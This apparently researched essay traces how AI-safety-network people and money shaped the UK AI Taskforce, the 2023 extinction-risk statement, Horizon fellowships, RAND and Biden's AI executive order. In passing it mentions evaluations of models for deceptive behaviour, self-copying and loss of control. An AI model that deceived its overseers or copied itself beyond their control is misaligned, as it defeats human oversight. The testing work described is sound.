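| Partner | What it does | Tie to the safety network | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Tests models for catastrophic risks | Close: project of the Alignment Research Center | 7 September |
| Redwood Research | AI safety research | Close: funded by Open Philanthropy | 7 September |
| Center for AI Safety | Safety research and advocacy | Close: funded by Open Philanthropy | 7 September |
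| RAND | Defence and policy research | Loose: Open Philanthropy is one of many funders | 7 September |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Public participation in governing technology | Loose: early FTX money | 7 September |
| Trail of Bits | Cybersecurity | None found | 7 September |
| Advai | Testing of AI systems | None found | Between the reports |
| Faculty | Applied AI, for government among others | None found | Between the reports |
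| Gryphon Scientific | Biosecurity | None found | Between the reports |
| Apollo Research | Tests models for deceptive behaviour | Close: works on loss of control | 30 October |
| OpenMined | Software for secure access to data and models | None found | 30 October |

Politico, which traced much of this money in September 2023, mistakenly called the Collective Intelligence Project the "Community Intelligence Project" and gave Holden Karnofsky's first name as Harold.

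| Group | Number | Close tie | Loose tie | None found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 9 | 4 (44%) | 3 (33%) | 2 (22%) |
| Administrative, security and other posts | 7 | 1 (14%) | 1 (14%) | 5 (71%) |
| All people | 16 | 5 (31%) | 4 (25%) | 7 (44%) |
| Partner organisations | 11 | 4 (36%) | 2 (18%) | 5 (45%) |

Five of the six partners that Hogarth announced in early September had some tie to the network, but only one of the five that followed did. This is roughly what the preparation account predicts, because a team with eight weeks left before a summit would naturally start with groups that already tested models for danger and look more widely once it had time. But Politico's article on the Taskforce's links to EA appeared a week after the first list, and the Taskforce may have broadened its choice of partners partly because of the criticism.

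### How recruitment worked

Hogarth began recruiting on Twitter on the day of his appointment, asking any "AI specialist or safety researcher" who wanted to build up the state's abilities to get in touch through an online form. The same day, ojorgensen copied the call to the EA Forum in *UK Foundation Model Task Force* (2023), adding that Hogarth "seems to take X-risks [existential risks] from AI seriously" but stressing that they had no connection with him or the Taskforce. The post shows only that a reader passed on a public advertisement, though it is sometimes offered as evidence that the government recruited through EA channels.

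Clifford's speech that June is better evidence, because he was advising the government and appealed directly to an EA audience. He told them there was "a huge gap of knowledge and context on both sides". He also predicted that the people soon to direct ARIA's grants would overlap with some prominent EA causes, and warned that talk of apocalypse was rarely a good way to persuade policymakers.

People from the network also entered government on secondment. In August 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was arranging to lend its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, to the technology department for one day a week until the summit. She was already informally advising several of the department's teams. Luke Kemp, a research affiliate at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Politico that there had definitely been a push to move people from organisations like these into policymaking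 jobs. Because Whittlestone's secondment was to the department rather than the Taskforce, she doesn't appear in the Taskforce's own lists, and counts based on those lists will miss others like her.

The job requirements narrowed the pool of candidates. *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*, a forum summary from that autumn, reports that the Taskforce told applicants it wanted help with "safety infrastructure" and risk assessments. The application form's examples of useful experience included testing large language models, training them and studying their effects on society. In mid-2023, the people who could test these models worked mostly at the labs, in a few university groups and at non-profits that the network had funded.

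Low pay probably narrowed the pool of recruits further. The Taskforce copied the Vaccine Taskforce's speed, but there is no sign that it was generally exempt from government pay rules. Hogarth wrote in September that it was subject to the same Treasury controls as the rest of the department. In October he said the hardest challenge so far was persuading leading researchers to join, and admitted, "We can't compete on compensation". Even in 2026, staff below the senior leaders could earn at most £145,000, according to The New York Times, and some of those staff had turned down packages worth millions. An employer that pays far less than its rivals will tend to attract people who already think the work is urgent, and in 2023 many of those people had come to that view through the safety network. This could explain much of the pattern in the tables even if nobody in government favoured EA.

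The network also helped in ways that don't appear in any personnel list. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, Hogarth thanked people who had been "rooting for the Taskforce behind the scenes". Some had urged their contacts to join, and others had used up goodwill with company leaders to promote its work. He added that he had known nothing about it, which, if true, suggests that nobody in London was directing the help.

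### What the years of experience hide

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, Rajkumar, who had three years of experience. Hogarth measured progress by the team's combined years of frontier experience. The total passed 50 after 11 weeks and reached 150 seven weeks later.

The growth was fast, but a starting point of three years makes any multiple look large. The measure also doesn't show where people gained their experience, so ten years at DeepMind count the same as ten at a safety non-profit. It doesn't separate full-time staff from people like Gal, who kept his Oxford post, or the two researchers on loan from the Collective Intelligence Project.

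The third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), was the first to give a headcount. It listed 23 technical researchers and put total "frontier" experience at 168 years. If both figures cover the same people, they averaged about seven years each. Seven years earlier, OpenAI had not yet released its first GPT model, so that experience must have included a good deal of earlier machine-learning research.

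Growth in the team's combined years of experience had also slowed sharply, with only 18 years added between November and January. Krueger had gone back to academia and advocacy. Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced as a research director in October, was leaving that role partly to continue her other projects. She was the most prominent specialist in present-day social harms among the early recruits. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who had worked with DeepMind since its early days, took over the research on AI's effects on society. In May, Hogarth reported a headcount of more than 30 in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) and no longer mentioned years of experience.

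### Did Hogarth turn the Taskforce toward safety?

The Taskforce's change of purpose is the strongest evidence for those who credit the network. In April it was supposed to build national AI capability, but it became a safety organisation under Hogarth, who had warned that AI could destroy humanity. If his appointment caused the change, one well-placed person who already worried about that danger redirected £100 million of public money.

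However, the most important decisions came before Hogarth's appointment. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes Sunak's meeting with the three lab chiefs in May. After some polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised them by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. He invited them to a safety summit and got each to agree to let the Taskforce test new models before release. He announced their promise on 12 June, six days before Hogarth became chair.

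One detail in that account looks wrong. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME that Sunak asked the executives why they had signed the extinction-risk statement, but the statement was not yet public. Either he had heard about it in advance, or his officials later conflated two conversations. The evidence for the access agreement doesn't depend on that detail, because Sunak confirmed the agreement publicly in June.

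When the UK government announced the Taskforce in April, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, already called safety and reliability the greatest capability that Britain could develop. But ministers planned to spend the Taskforce's money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services.

Hogarth made safety nearly the whole job of the Taskforce. On 18 June the UK government still described a body that would also seize the "extraordinary opportunities" of AI, but in his Twitter thread that day Hogarth wrote that "we have £100m to spend on AI safety". He did not mention the public-service pilots, due by late October, in either of his 2023 reports.

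So the prime minister changed direction before choosing a chair who suited the new direction. A different chair would still have inherited the summit and the labs' promise of access, but might well have split the money between testing and the original economic plan.

How much credit the network deserves for Hogarth is also uncertain, since his career belongs to the technology circle. LBC's *Tech investor Ian Hogarth to chair Government's AI taskforce* (2023) reported that he studied AI at Cambridge, then started the concert service Songkick and co-founded the venture capital firm Plural. ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK's new leader for AI safety?* said he had reportedly invested in more than 40 start-ups. His known financial link to AI safety was as an investor in the safety company Conjecture and in Anthropic, and there is no record of a grant to him or a job at one of the network's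 institutes. But he shared the network's central fear. The word "seems" in the EA Forum notice suggests he was an outsider, because a member of a close-knit community would hardly write that way about one of its own. Hogarth is best described as a member of the technology circle who had come to agree with the safety network.

### Rajkumar, Leung and Irving

Donelan recruited Rajkumar before the government turned toward AI safety. He paused his doctorate to join the department in April 2023, the month ministers announced the Taskforce's economic plan. Having a safety-minded researcher in the department was evidently not enough to change that plan. By July Rajkumar and Hogarth were hiring together. Rajkumar may also have helped to bring in his doctoral supervisor, Krueger, who later came to work with the Taskforce.

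When Rajkumar left in August 2024, UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* reported that he had advised the department and its predecessor for two years, and he gave the same length of service himself. That would put his arrival in 2022, before ChatGPT. Hogarth's date of April 2023 may refer to when Rajkumar started full-time work. His arrival in 2022 would be a small example of the state preparing before the shock of ChatGPT. Clifford said that few people deserved more credit than Rajkumar for Britain's progress in building AI expertise inside the state.

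Leung came from OpenAI in October 2023, after the change of purpose and the labs' promise of access. She had worked on the governance of advanced AI for years, and Hogarth recommended her 2019 Oxford doctoral thesis to readers of his October report. She became the institute's chief technology officer in May 2024 and later also advised the prime minister on AI. In September 2026 she gave up both full-time posts for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records. She also advises a new "AI Taskforce", separate from the 2023 one. Ilott heads it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Of the three cases, Leung's fits the preparation account best, because the Cabinet Office credits her with a leading role in establishing the institute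 and with helping to build its research programme.

Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and then at Google DeepMind, joined in April 2024. He was best known for "debate", a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can supervise systems more capable than the judge. In July 2023 a possible recruit had told Hogarth and Rajkumar that they might hire some good people but would perhaps never get someone like Irving. Seven months later Hogarth announced that they had hired him.

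Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he joined because safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and because governments could help companies coordinate on safer choices. He was also uneasy living day to day with the argument that safety work inside a lab does enough good to outweigh the harm of speeding up AI development. He consulted many people before moving, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice. While interviewing, he asked what he would do there if others already had the testing covered. Someone asked him what he thought, and he filled a whiteboard with topics.

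Irving and Leung also show how hard it is to separate the safety network from the labs. Both came to government directly from large companies, and both had spent years on the network's central problem. Critics and defenders of the institute can therefore count them as industry recruits, based on their last employer, or as part of the network, based on the subject of their work, depending on which suits their argument.

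### Who else could have tested the models

Before the institute existed, ARC Evals had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether their systems could copy themselves and adapt without human help. TIME therefore slightly overstated the case when it reported that only the AI companies themselves could do this kind of safety testing before then. Still, ARC Evals was American and needed the companies' permission. In Britain, the most obvious experts worked for Google DeepMind, which could hardly provide the independent check Hogarth wanted on companies "marking their own homework".

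Several other British organisations could have done part of the work. GCHQ had expertise in hacking and AI, and one of its AI specialists, Adam Beaumont, was the institute's interim director by May 2026. The British companies Faculty and Advai had technical staff. Universities could supply senior researchers with no known tie to the network, such as Gal and Summerfield. The Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI, was another candidate. However, Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher there, called the focus on existential risk a dangerous distraction from harms that AI was already causing. If her colleagues agreed, the Turing might have built a testing programme around bias and privacy.

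In the summer of 2023 the government asked the labs for their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, and the labs refused. Officials then realised they could run their planned tests through an ordinary chat interface. In one such test, which Irving later explained to TIME, testers ask for detailed help with a harmless virus, because a model that can give it could do the same for a dangerous one. A biologist and a few good engineers could do much of this work without having studied AI alignment.

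Without the network's recruits, the Taskforce would probably still have tested frontier models, since Sunak had already secured access to them and wanted results. It would have started more slowly and relied more on the intelligence services. Hacking and biological weapons would have been natural subjects for it, and Trail of Bits and Gryphon Scientific could have helped with both. If the prime minister had lost interest, fewer people inside the Taskforce would have objected to going back to public-service pilots.

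Without the network, the Taskforce would have had the most trouble replacing its tests for loss of control. Its partners for that work were ARC Evals, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, all close to the network. Hogarth's researchers planned ten-minute demonstrations for Bletchley Park on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. A team recruited from GCHQ, the universities and British companies could probably have prepared the demonstrations on misuse and harm to society by November. For loss of control, it would have had to borrow tests from the main alternative source, the safety teams at the companies whose models it was testing.

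## Who signed the extinction-risk statement, and why

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the sentence that Sunak would read aloud in October. It called for the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority, on a level with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it by the time it was published. The Center's *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* now puts the total above 700.

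How much credit the safety network deserves for those signatures depends on why people signed. Some had worried about AI for years, others had become alarmed only recently because of the latest models, and a third group ran companies that might gain from the warning.

### How the statement was made

The idea for the statement came from David Krueger, the Cambridge professor who joined the Taskforce later that year. In April, Krueger (2023) asked New Scientist readers in *Facing ai extinction* why more experts weren't speaking up. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers.

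Krueger says he "initiated" the statement, while the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* calls it the center's own work. The two accounts are compatible. Krueger suggested a single sentence instead of a long letter, so that more people could agree to it. The center, which Dan Hendrycks had founded after finishing his doctorate at Berkeley, wrote the text and ran the campaign.

Hendrycks told The New York Times that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about which dangers were real and what to do about them (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). He thought a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He also thought that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many more admitted to the same fears in private.

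The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives the related aim of creating "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. A researcher who expects colleagues to laugh will keep quiet, even if half of them are keeping quiet for the same reason. A public list of names shows them all at once that others share their concern, so they no longer have that reason to keep quiet.

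The organisers first approached a few famous scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, and the text then spread to several of the big labs, where some employees signed. Starting with them made signing safer for everyone who came later. The Center for AI Safety confirmed each name by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The checks were slow. Under the launch post, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, one reader complained that no new names had appeared since at least the day before the announcement, and a helper replied that a team was checking them as fast as it could.

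The statement's brevity also attracted at least one signer who didn't believe it, so the several hundred signers did not all hold the same view. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed because he thought AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, as a risk to take seriously without panicking. Two days after the statement was published, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI could cause human extinction and should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". He added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

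Open Philanthropy provided much of the funding for the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the statement. Besides the $5.2 million grant of late 2022, it recommended $4 million in April 2023, the month before the statement was published, as Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023) records. Another $1.4 million from Open Philanthropy supported a fellowship for philosophers, a workshop and research prizes. The two larger grants were for general support, so they paid for the staff and office that made the campaign possible but were not earmarked for it. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, and Jaan Tallinn both signed the statement.

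That October the foundation made a last payment of $1.9 million to the center, enough for about a year of running costs, which Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety exit grant October 2023* (2023) calls an "exit grant". It would have been strange to stop funding the center then if the foundation had seen it as its main way to influence governments.

### Comparison with the pause letter

Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute had tried a different approach with the pause letter.

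| | Pause letter | Extinction-risk statement |
|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 | 30 May 2023 |
| Length | Several paragraphs | 22 words |
| Demand | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, with a government moratorium if labs refused | Treat the risk as a global priority |
| Dangers named | Propaganda, lost jobs, human obsolescence, loss of control | Extinction |
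| Signatures | Over 1,000 at first, later more than 30,000 | Over 350 at first, later more than 700 |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | None | All three |

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, signed both the pause letter and the extinction-risk statement. The pause letter had far more signatures and a much clearer request, but no large developer stopped training. The heads of the companies that would have had to stop signed the statement because it didn't ask them to. A warning from AI developers was harder for politicians to dismiss than one from the developers' critics, and the statement left the choice of policy open.

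### Researchers who had worried for years

Krueger was already afraid of superintelligent AI when he began studying deep learning under Bengio in Montreal. He told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that he had come across the argument that it was dangerous online, from people outside the field, and had hoped leading experts would explain why it was wrong. He found that hardly any of them had thought about it.

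Others in this group had been public about their fears for just as long. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose online writing introduced many people to the subject, had been warning about it since the early 2000s. Russell had argued in newspapers since 2014 that the field was not taking the danger seriously. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had helped found the Future of Life Institute that year.

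None of these people were worried because of ChatGPT, and they gained little by signing. The credit for their signatures belongs to the network, or to the writings it grew out of. But they were also the least surprising names on the list, and ministers could have heard from most of them in 2022.

### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks. Both changed their minds about AI's risks and explained why.

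Hinton told The New York Times at the start of May 2023 that he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer did. He had just given up his job at Google to speak more freely about the risks, and he began giving interviews weeks before the statement appeared, so neither commercial interest nor the organisers' invitation can explain why he spoke out.

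Bengio's first public step was to sign the pause letter. The day after the extinction-risk statement came out, he told the BBC, "You could say I feel lost." He added that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had known how fast AI would develop. In July he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might take only years or a few decades.

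Bengio's case is a particularly good test of whether cultivation worked, because Krueger had been his student. Krueger says he had talked about extinction "every chance I get" for over a decade, so Bengio must have heard the argument long before 2023, but it didn't move him to campaign until the models improved. Already knowing the argument may have helped him change his mind quickly once the evidence changed, though Hinton changed his just as fast.

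GPT-4 also surprised people much closer to the safety network. The speaker in *AGI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR AI, recalled a February 2023 alignment workshop where Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained why people should take human-level AI seriously. The speaker sensed some hesitation even then. GPT-4 came out about two weeks later, and its abilities surprised him and, he thought, much of the field.

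### The heads of the labs

Several of the most important executives who signed the statement had been public about their fears for years, so they could not have invented them in 2023 to influence regulation. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his top risk for the century. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Dario Amodei was a lead author of a well-known 2016 paper on technical safety problems. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private, which may well be true of some other executives.

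Still, sincere belief doesn't explain why someone signs a particular document. Altman was asking for government licences for the most powerful models that same month, and the statement gave his request some urgency without committing OpenAI to anything. The three heads had declined to sign the pause letter, which would have delayed their work by six months. They might have agreed about the risk but thought a pause unworkable or dangerous. Hendrycks offered a less flattering explanation in Fox News' *Next generation arms race could cause 'extinction' event*, warning that the companies had no incentive to slow down. That explanation is also compatible with lab leaders sincerely fearing where the race leads.

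Of the first 50 people on the center's list, 20 worked at companies building AI: 12 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and eight at Microsoft, xAI, Inflection, Stability AI or the rest of Google. (Two are listed as co-founders of xAI, which Elon Musk launched that July, so the center has updated the list since publication.) The other 30 included professors from China and the United States, the research chief of a Russian AI association, a climate campaigner, a former UN disarmament chief and a congressman.

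Meta's absence complicates the view that the warning was simply marketing. Its leaders had as much to gain as anyone from making AI sound powerful, yet none signed. LeCun, who led its AI research, thought the fear was unfounded. But Meta also gave away its models, and rules written for dangerous technology would have threatened that practice. Leaders' beliefs matched their companies' interests both at Meta and at the labs, so the list of signatories cannot show whether belief or interest mattered more. The lab heads' long-held beliefs best explain why they were willing to sign a statement, and self-interest helps explain why they signed this one.

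### Was the concern already common?

Surveys can test Hendrycks's claim that many researchers had worried in silence. AI Impacts, the research group that Katja Grace co-founded, ran three large surveys of researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. These surveys do not measure opinion in 2026. Each time, respondents gave probabilities, adding up to 100%, for five possible long-run effects of machines that could do every task better than people. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

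| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Median chance of the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| Summer 2022, before ChatGPT | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| Autumn 2023, after the statement | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

In 2022, 48% of those who answered gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. In its last two surveys, the group also asked some respondents what probability they put on "future AI advances causing human extinction" or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was again 5% in both surveys.

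These results support Hendrycks. Many researchers acknowledged the risk in an anonymous survey months before ChatGPT appeared, and neither the chatbot nor the statement visibly raised their estimates. However, most of the people invited didn't reply, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to. A researcher can also put the risk at 5% without thinking that governments should treat it like nuclear war.

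Expected dates did move closer. In 2022 survey respondents as a group gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later the date was 2047. Hinton and Bengio said they had once expected the danger in their grandchildren's time but now thought they might live to see it. The new models seem to have made an existing worry urgent, while the statement made it easier to express. Less famous academics and lab employees were probably the ones who needed that help, because the best-known signatories had already spoken out.

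### What governments did with it

The statement came too late to begin the British turn. Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* reported that Sunak first publicly acknowledged an "existential" threat after meeting the lab heads on 24 May, before the statement was released. TIME reported that he asked them that day why they had signed the statement. None of them had signed the pause letter, so if he did ask, he must have meant this statement and heard about it while the center was still collecting names.

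The statement gave Sunak a respectable authority to cite. He shared it online within a day or so and wrote, "The government is looking very carefully at this", as STV News reported in *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*.

The evidence from Washington is weaker. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety pointed out that the White House press secretary had laughed at a question about extinction a few months earlier, and that the administration's new research plan now called for work on existential risk. But the White House released that plan on 23 May, a week before the statement, so both were probably responses to the same alarm.

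Krueger had hoped governments would do more. He told Mattila that he soon left the British institute, partly because he could not continue his public campaigning there and partly because he thought technical research and safety tests were not enough to address the danger.

### The charge of distraction

Many critics thought the statement drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. In a post that the Columbia Journalism Review quoted, the linguist Emily Bender wrote that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use, bias and polluted information. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who made a more careful case, thought most signatories themselves believed that runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance nobody could predict. If so, they argued, more weight should go to more urgent risks, such as inequality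 and the use of AI by governments and companies to undermine freedom. Schneier agreed with them, although he had signed the statement.

The organisers replied that people could worry about both kinds of harm. The preamble began with the "important and urgent risks from AI" that experts were already discussing, and Hendrycks said societies could manage several risks at once. The center argued that one rule could often address both kinds of harm. It endorsed a proposal from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, to make developers legally liable for damage their systems cause. Such a law would cover copyright infringement as well as assistance with chemical weapons.

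Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested the distraction argument in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence about newspaper readers, but ministers have to divide limited staff, money and summits among issues. Sunak devoted his one summit in the autumn of 2023 to frontier AI.

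## Fellows, think tanks and the American executive order

The safety network spent far more in Washington than in London, much of it on people. By the autumn of 2023 Open Philanthropy was supporting fellows in Senate offices, think tanks whose staff testified to Congress, and research at RAND, which has advised the US government for 75 years. President Biden's executive order of 30 October used a computing threshold that a RAND scientist had suggested to senators six weeks earlier. But many of the order's 111 pages dealt with the concerns of people outside the network.

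### How Horizon placed its fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service finds people who know about AI or biosecurity and places them in government offices and think tanks. Its fellowship worked like this:

1. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Horizon's founders ran the scheme as consultants to the foundation until they had a legal entity that could pay fellows directly.
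2. Horizon selected and trained the fellows. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy promised to consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also said it valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview.
3. A congressional office or federal agency took on a fellow without paying the salary. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay people who work in government.
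4. The host office directed the fellow's work. Some hosts later hired their fellows, as the Senate Commerce Committee did.

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* counted more than a dozen AI fellows. The three senators leading the work on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the House Science Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

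Horizon's fellows were a tiny share of congressional staff. By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Congress has well over 10,000 staff, so even if all 15 had served at once, they would have made up less than 0.15% of the total. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment for donors, counts more than 50 placements once agencies and think tanks are included. The fellows' share of staff understates their importance, though, because few other congressional staff knew much about AI. At least two fellows attended the closed Senate forum where technology executives discussed AI with senators in September 2023.

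The critics Politico quoted objected mainly to who was paying the fellows. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has an interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

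Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship had no policy goals, did not test applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the foundation had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even at the start. Both men said that other organisations fund similar fellowships. Their answers are consistent with the 2022 document, but a funder that advertises its interests will attract applicants who share them, even without a test. Levine would not say how much the foundation had spent on fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not say what share of Horizon's current funding came from the foundation.

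The fellows' effect on policy is much harder to establish. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law that funds American chipmaking and research. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Two years later Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. The fellows had access to lawmakers, but none of these accounts connects a fellow to a particular clause or vote.

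### RAND under Jason Matheny

Jason Matheny had a role in most of the network's Washington institutions. He was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank funded largely by Open Philanthropy. He worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, then became head of RAND. He sat on Horizon's advisory board, and in September 2023 he joined the five-member trust that helps oversee Anthropic. RAND said it had reviewed that position for conflicts of interest and that he had no financial interest in the company.

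Open Philanthropy gave RAND $26 million in 2023, all to be spent at Matheny's discretion:

- April: $5.5 million, which he used for a technology policy training programme and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*.
- May: $10 million for biosecurity.
- October: $10.5 million, which the foundation lists under risks from advanced AI in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023).

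RAND said its rules prevented any funder from influencing its findings. Its staff did promote policies that the foundation's AI programme favoured. In April Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND who had worked in the Biden White House, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the document was not yet final.

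That October, Matheny told an internal RAND meeting that the organization's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action due the following week. The administration had tightened limits on AI chip sales to China earlier that month. As chief executive, Matheny had good reason to tell staff that their work mattered, and "informed" could mean anything from a minor contribution to writing a full draft.

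Politico reported in December that RAND had contributed much more than background analysis. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican opponent of the order, summarised the article in a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). By his account, Alstott and colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, on safety and security. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions, and RAND also told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. His staff could have sent drafts without him, so the dispute is over how much they wrote. Cruz is not a neutral source on that question, and he wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic.

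### The drafters' own accounts

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the work on the order. His concern about AI grew out of years of worry about social media's effects on children and politics. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a November 2023 Politico Magazine profile, describes a meeting in spring 2023 with Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and two colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, which Reed had helped set up. They told him that society had already lost its first battle with AI, over social media. They warned that new systems would soon exploit flaws in computer code instantly and copy a voice from three seconds of speech.

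Reed said the meeting strengthened his fear that people would no longer be able to tell what was real. He acknowledged that the White House worried about homemade bioweapons, but added, "we're just as worried about what scammers can do." Asked to choose between present and future harms, he said his job was "to lose sleep over both".

ChatGPT also made an impression on the president. In March 2023 his science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, took a laptop into the Oval Office to show it to him. *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024) traces the order directly to the shock of ChatGPT. Reed told Fortune (2023) that Biden, who had seen fake images of himself and his dog, was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". According to ABC News' *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order*, former president Barack Obama also helped by contacting AI companies, academics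 and civil-society leaders.

In *International AI Policy* (2024), an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, White House special adviser on AI Ben Buchanan presented the executive order as a more concrete version of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The White House had published the Blueprint, a non-binding document on discrimination, privacy and automated decisions, in October 2022, before ChatGPT. Buchanan said the order covered health care, hiring and housing, with some national security "but not a ton". He described it this way even though he had worked at CSET and might be expected to emphasise the network's concerns.

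Reed's profile does not mention RAND, but aides rarely publicize which outsiders sent them text, so the omission is only weak evidence against Politico's December report. The accounts are better evidence of what motivated the people in charge, and none of them credits an institute in the safety network.

### Tracing the provisions

Section 4 of the order is the best place to look for the network's proposals. On 19 September, Alstott had made six recommendations to a Senate subcommittee, which are printed in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023). Cruz claimed that the order captured all six. The table below compares the recommendations with the order's text, most of it from the Federal Register (2023).

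| Alstott's proposal | What the order contained |
|---|---|
| Report computing clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, secure them, and check customers who run very large computations | Owners had to report the location and power of clusters above a set speed; the Commerce Department had to propose similar reports on foreign cloud customers |
| Require security measures for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations had to report their security measures |
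| Independent review before training, during it and before release, with the possibility of holding back unsafe models | Developers had to report the results of safety tests; no power to hold back a model |
| A safe harbour where companies could share safety problems | None in the sections on safety guidelines and reporting |
| Customer checks for gene-synthesis companies, and screening of the DNA they make | A screening framework, tied to federal research funding |

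Cruz exaggerated. The reporting ideas survived in a weaker form, but the review that could have stopped a release did not.

The order's threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations for training a model is the closest thing to an identifiable trace of the networks' influence. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10²³. The order also set a threshold for computing clusters of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that speed, running at full theoretical capacity, would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to train a model at the 10²⁶ threshold.

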